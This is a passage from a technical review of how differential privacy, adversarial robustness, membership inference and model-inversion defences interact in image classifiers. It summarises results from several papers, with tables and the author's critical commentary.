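| DP-SGD | 88.3% | 53.2% | 3.3% | 89.74% |
| DP-CERT, random noise | 95.7% | 75.8% | 41.8% | 87.61% |
| DP-CERT, adversarial copies | 96.0% | 75.9% | 44.3% | 87.89% |

On CIFAR-10, DP-CERT raised certified accuracy from 3.3% to 44.3% but lowered clean accuracy by about two points. Random noise did nearly as well as adversarial copies and needs much less computation.

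This improvement comes from training on altered pictures, not from privacy. The ordinary network in the table trained without them, so its 9.5% isn't a fair measure of what is possible without privacy. To show how much privacy lowers certified accuracy, the table would need a non-private network trained on the same altered pictures.

The first two rows are a fairer comparison, since neither network trained on noisy pictures. DP-SGD was ahead on MNIST and slightly behind on Fashion-MNIST. The CIFAR-10 figures are not very informative, because a classifier that gives the same answer to every picture would score 10%. At a noise level of 0.5, the two networks were almost equal, at 9.7% and 9.8%. *Augment then Smooth* concludes that well-trained private networks don't always have worse certified robustness than ordinary ones.

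But averages over all pictures may hide differences between them. On MNIST, DP-SGD split the digits into two groups, one with small gradients with respect to the picture and one with very large gradients, and the second group may be easy to attack. Ordinary training produced a single group. *Augment then Smooth* suggests that clipping causes the split by reducing the influence of hard examples, so the network never properly learns them. In Bu and Zhang's linear model, however, clipping helps because it limits the influence of hard examples. The effect of clipping may therefore depend on whether hard examples pull the decision boundary to a worse place or teach the network something it needs.

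Private training does directly protect against one kind of attack, tampering with the training set. If an attacker adds or removes a few examples, the guarantee limits how much the distribution of trained networks can change. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* combines this limit with randomised smoothing to certify answers against backdoors, where an attacker plants examples in the training set and later alters the test picture to match. Its certificate covers a fixed number of added or removed training examples together with changes to the test picture within a fixed radius. The vote must run over separately trained networks as well as noisy copies of the test picture, so it needs far more computation than smoothing a single network.

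## Other privacy defences and the reverse effect

DP-SGD limits how much any single picture can influence a network. Adversarial training tends to increase that influence, which can reveal which pictures the network trained on. *Privacy Risks of Securing Machine Learning Models against Adversarial Examples* (Song, Shokri and Mittal, 2019) measured this leak for six defences. Three were forms of adversarial training, and the other three trained the network on an upper bound on the worst loss within r.

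### Robust networks and membership inference

The attacker in these experiments has a labelled picture and guesses that it was in the training set if the network gives the correct label a probability above some threshold. With equal numbers of training pictures and new pictures,

accuracy of the guesses = ½ + ½ · (share of training pictures above the threshold − share of new pictures above it)

For robust networks, Song and colleagues also tried a version that first alters the picture with PGD and then applies the threshold. They always used the threshold that worked best, so their figures apply to a well-informed attacker.

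On CIFAR-10, the attacker guessed correctly 57.43% of the time against an ordinary network and 75.67% of the time against one trained adversarially at r = 8/255. Blind guessing gives 50%, so adversarial training made the attacker's advantage over chance about 3.5 times as large. On Yale Face, a small set of photographs of 38 people, one of the bound-based defences made that advantage 4.5 times as large.

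Most of the CIFAR-10 leak comes from the network's poor generalisation under attack, which Schmidt and colleagues also found. The robust network correctly classified 96.08% of attacked training pictures but only 46.61% of attacked test pictures. Someone who guessed "training picture" whenever the network classified a picture correctly under PGD attack would be right 74.7% of the time, nearly as often as with the best threshold.

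Song and colleagues also directly tested the influence of single training pictures. Six times, they removed ten pictures, retrained the network and recorded how much its confidence on those ten changed. The changes were larger for the robust network. Sixty pictures are a small sample, but the test measured something close to the influence that differential privacy limits. The leak also grew with the training radius, from 66.54% correct guesses at 2/255 to 75.67% at 8/255.

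On Fashion-MNIST, networks trained with the bound-based defences leaked less than an ordinary network. Guesses about whether a picture was in the training set were right at most 52.67% of the time, against 57.12% for the ordinary network. The defended networks fitted even their training pictures poorly, so their outputs on those pictures were similar to their outputs on new ones.

Robustness and privacy can also improve together. On Yale Face, adding a penalty for differences between the network's scores on clean and adversarial pictures raised robust accuracy on test pictures from 77.63% to 88.52% and lowered the privacy attacker's accuracy from 68.83% to 63.14%. The attacker was still more accurate than against an ordinary network (55.85%), and Song and colleagues leave open whether the conflict between robustness and privacy is fundamental.

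### Reducing the leak

An average over all pictures can hide a severe privacy leak for a few. In *DeMem*, Luo and Li (2024) therefore measured how many training pictures an attacker can identify while mistaking only one in a thousand new pictures for a training picture. Their attack uses 128 networks, and each picture was used to train half of them.

DeMem adds a penalty to adversarial training. If ℓᵢ is the loss on picture i and ℓ̄ is the average loss in the batch, training minimises

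average loss + λ · average of (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)²

| Data and training method | Training pictures identified, without and with DeMem | Robust accuracy, without and with DeMem |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PGD | 20.29% and 12.39% | 35.96% and 35.03% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 12.07% and 8.47% | 44.36% and 42.86% |
| CIFAR-100, PGD | 67.23% and 64.65% | 15.78% and 15.63% |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 52.60% and 47.80% | 18.93% and 16.77% |

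TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked pictures. The gain is substantial on CIFAR-10, but on CIFAR-100 an attacker can still identify about half or more of the training pictures.

Luo and Li say the gain arises because the penalty stops the network from memorising unusual pictures, which tend to have high losses. I doubt this explanation, because the formula multiplies each picture's gradient by 1 + 2λ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) and so gives high-loss pictures more weight. The gain may come from the easy pictures instead, since the penalty keeps their losses from falling as far.

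They also combined adversarial training with DP-SGD. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell from 81.34% to 38.64% and robust accuracy from 35.96% to 23.94%, even though the noise multiplier of 0.05 was far too small for a useful privacy guarantee. They conclude that simply combining the two methods isn't viable. However, Bu and Zhang combined them at ε = 2 with much smaller accuracy losses by training only the last layer of a pretrained network.

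### Defences against reconstruction

Model inversion aims to find out what the training data looked like. In face recognition, the attacker has the network's weights and an image generator G that has learned from other people's faces. The attacker searches for a generator input z whose face the network confidently labels as person c:

minimise L(θ, G(z), c) over z

*Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested defences against this attack on FaceScrub, a set of photographs of 530 celebrities, and on 1,000 people from CelebA. A reconstruction counted as successful if a separate classifier, the evaluator, identified the right person. On FaceScrub, the attack succeeded 88.2% of the time against an undefended ResNet-152.

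Three of the defences are meant to reduce how much information about the training pictures the network holds. MID and BiDO penalise statistical dependence between the pictures and the network's inner layers, while TL-DMI trains only the later layers of a publicly pretrained network. MID lowered the success rate to 39.1%, BiDO to 78.0% and TL-DMI to 19.0%.

Torp and colleagues doubted that less information was the reason. They deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every training picture before training, and the attack still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% against an undefended network of similar accuracy.

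They suspected that the defences worked by making networks rely on non-robust features, which don't look like a face. If so, the more private networks should be easier to attack. AutoAttack at the usual radius of 8/255 couldn't test this because it reduced almost every network's accuracy to zero, so they used radii of 0.0025, 0.0005 and 0.00001. Even the largest is about two thirds of one brightness step, too small a change for an ordinary image file to store, so these tests measure fragility rather than a practical threat.

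At r = 0.0005, the undefended network had 89.9% robust accuracy, BiDO 84.7%, MID 77.0% and TL-DMI 0.0%. Across 18 networks, a regression on clean accuracy and the three robust accuracies explained 95% of the variance in reconstruction success (R² = 0.95). In this regression, a drop of one percentage point in reconstruction success goes with a drop in robust accuracy of 0.31 points at the largest radius, 5.4 at the middle one and 0.91 at the smallest.

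These ratios of robust accuracy lost to reconstruction prevented are easy to misread, because each is 1 divided by a regression slope. At the middle radius, one point less robust accuracy went with only about 0.18 points less reconstruction, which gives a ratio of about 5.4. This ratio is the highest because the relationship is weakest there, and its 95% interval runs from 2.9 to 58.3. Four predictors are also a lot for 18 networks, several of which use the same defence.

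### Anti-adversarial training

The regression can't show that fragility causes privacy. TL-DMI, for example, freezes the early layers, which might make the network fragile and hinder reconstruction for separate reasons. Torp and colleagues therefore designed a training method that makes networks fragile on purpose. For each picture x of person y, it picks another person y′ at random and minimises

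L(θ, x, y) + λ · [ min over ‖v‖ ≤ r of L(θ, x + v, y′) ]

PGD finds a tiny alteration that moves the current network's prediction towards y′. The network then learns to predict y′ for the altered picture and y for the original. This training pushes the network to rely more on the patterns in the alteration and less on the visible face, much as in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

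They trained ten ResNet-152 networks on FaceScrub and randomly chose five to receive the extra term. Reconstruction succeeded 84% of the time without the term and 6.5% with it. This is stronger evidence than the regression because the networks made fragile were chosen at random, not determined by the design of a defence. Differences in data, architecture or frozen layers can't explain the gap, and it is far too large to be chance.

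The experiment shows that the extra term hinders reconstruction, but less clearly how. The term may have made the attack's search fail, as in gradient masking, leaving the face recoverable by a better search.

The training that provided this privacy also severely reduced robustness. The main network trained this way had 93.9% clean accuracy, but its accuracy fell to 11.9% at r = 0.00001, about one four-hundredth of a brightness step.

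### Stronger attacks and a weaker fit

In October 2026, the same researchers tested whether the search had failed. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the loss that the attack minimises and multiplied its learning rate by ten. They compared 13 training methods, including defences that interfere with the attack's gradients. NegLS makes the network overconfident, and Trap-MID plants a hidden pattern for the attack to find instead of a face. MixUp, a common training method, blends pairs of pictures and their labels.

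They also scored the reconstructions with a second evaluator, which they had trained adversarially. The table shows results for ResNet-152 on FaceScrub. The last two columns give the highest success rate across the standard attack and two stronger versions.

| Training | Robust accuracy, r = 0.0005 | Standard attack | Best attack | Best attack, robust evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.3% | 82.3% | 96.9% | 76.4% |
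| TL-DMI | 0.0% | 15.1% | 45.9% | 33.8% |
| NegLS | 78.4% | 10.5% | 69.2% | 47.6% |
| Trap-MID | 0.0% | 40.1% | 87.3% | 65.5% |
| MixUp | 78.9% | 48.8% | 90.6% | 71.9% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 87.7% | 43.0% | 63.2% | 96.0% |
| Anti-adversarial | 0.0% | 5.8% | 5.8% | 4.2% |

Much of the apparent privacy of NegLS and Trap-MID came from testing them with weak attacks. Anti-adversarial training withstood the two stronger attacks, so its apparent privacy is less likely to be the result of a failed search, although neither attack was designed specifically against it. Smith and colleagues treat anti-adversarial training as an experimental tool, not a practical defence.

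The results for adversarial training depend on the evaluator. The ordinary evaluator recognised fewer faces reconstructed from the adversarially trained network than from the undefended one, while the robust evaluator recognised more. A third measure, the distance between reconstructions and real photographs according to a face-recognition network, agreed with the ordinary evaluator's ranking. Earlier low-resolution experiments had found that adversarial training makes reconstruction easier, but the results here don't establish whether that holds for larger pictures.

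Smith and colleagues then tested the July regression on 32 networks from eight training methods not used to fit it. R² fell from 0.95 to 0.317. When they refitted the regression on 16 networks that had the original defences or none, it predicted the other 32 with an R² of 0.598. Using the stronger attacks and the robust evaluator together raised R² to 0.740, with a typical error of about 16 percentage points.

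The link between robustness and reconstruction therefore extends beyond the original defences, but it is much weaker than it first appeared. Eight of the 32 networks were adversarially trained, and their high robust accuracy and high reconstruction rates under the robust evaluator probably improve the fit. Trap-MID and TL-DMI had nearly the same robust accuracy at all three small radii, yet the best attack succeeded almost twice as often against Trap-MID. The estimated change in reconstruction per point of robust accuracy isn't stable either. In all four refitted regressions, higher robust accuracy at the smallest radius was associated with less reconstruction, the reverse of the July result.

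### Likeness, membership and DP-SGD

None of these defences against reconstruction provides a differential privacy guarantee. They make known attacks less successful, but a better attack can undo that protection, as happened with NegLS.

A network that resists reconstruction can still reveal which examples were in its training set. Torp and colleagues trained a network on FaceScrub with scrambled labels. It memorised 99.6% of the labels, and reconstruction failed because they no longer matched the faces. But an attacker who knew the label assigned to a photograph could check whether the network returned it, and so tell almost perfectly whether the photograph was in the training set.

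Differential privacy usually hides the presence of one photograph, but the CelebA experiments used about 30 photographs of each person. If the guarantee for one photograph is ε = 1, applying the definition 30 times gives only ε = 30 for all of them together. That guarantee allows a person's photographs to make a given training result up to about ten trillion (e^30) times more likely. DP-SGD may still hinder reconstruction in practice, but this guarantee doesn't ensure it.

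The 13 training methods in the October comparison did not include DP-SGD, so a trade-off between robustness and resistance to reconstruction doesn't show that clipping and noise make networks fragile. The direct experiments on DP-SGD are better evidence of whether they do.

Nobody appears to have tested these reconstruction defences on common corruptions, and random noise would be an informative first test. For pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, an alteration with r = 0.00001 has an l2 size of at most 0.0039. If the boundaries of the anti-adversarially trained network are roughly flat, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 (about 2.5 brightness steps), which people would hardly notice, should make it err at least a third of the time on most pictures.
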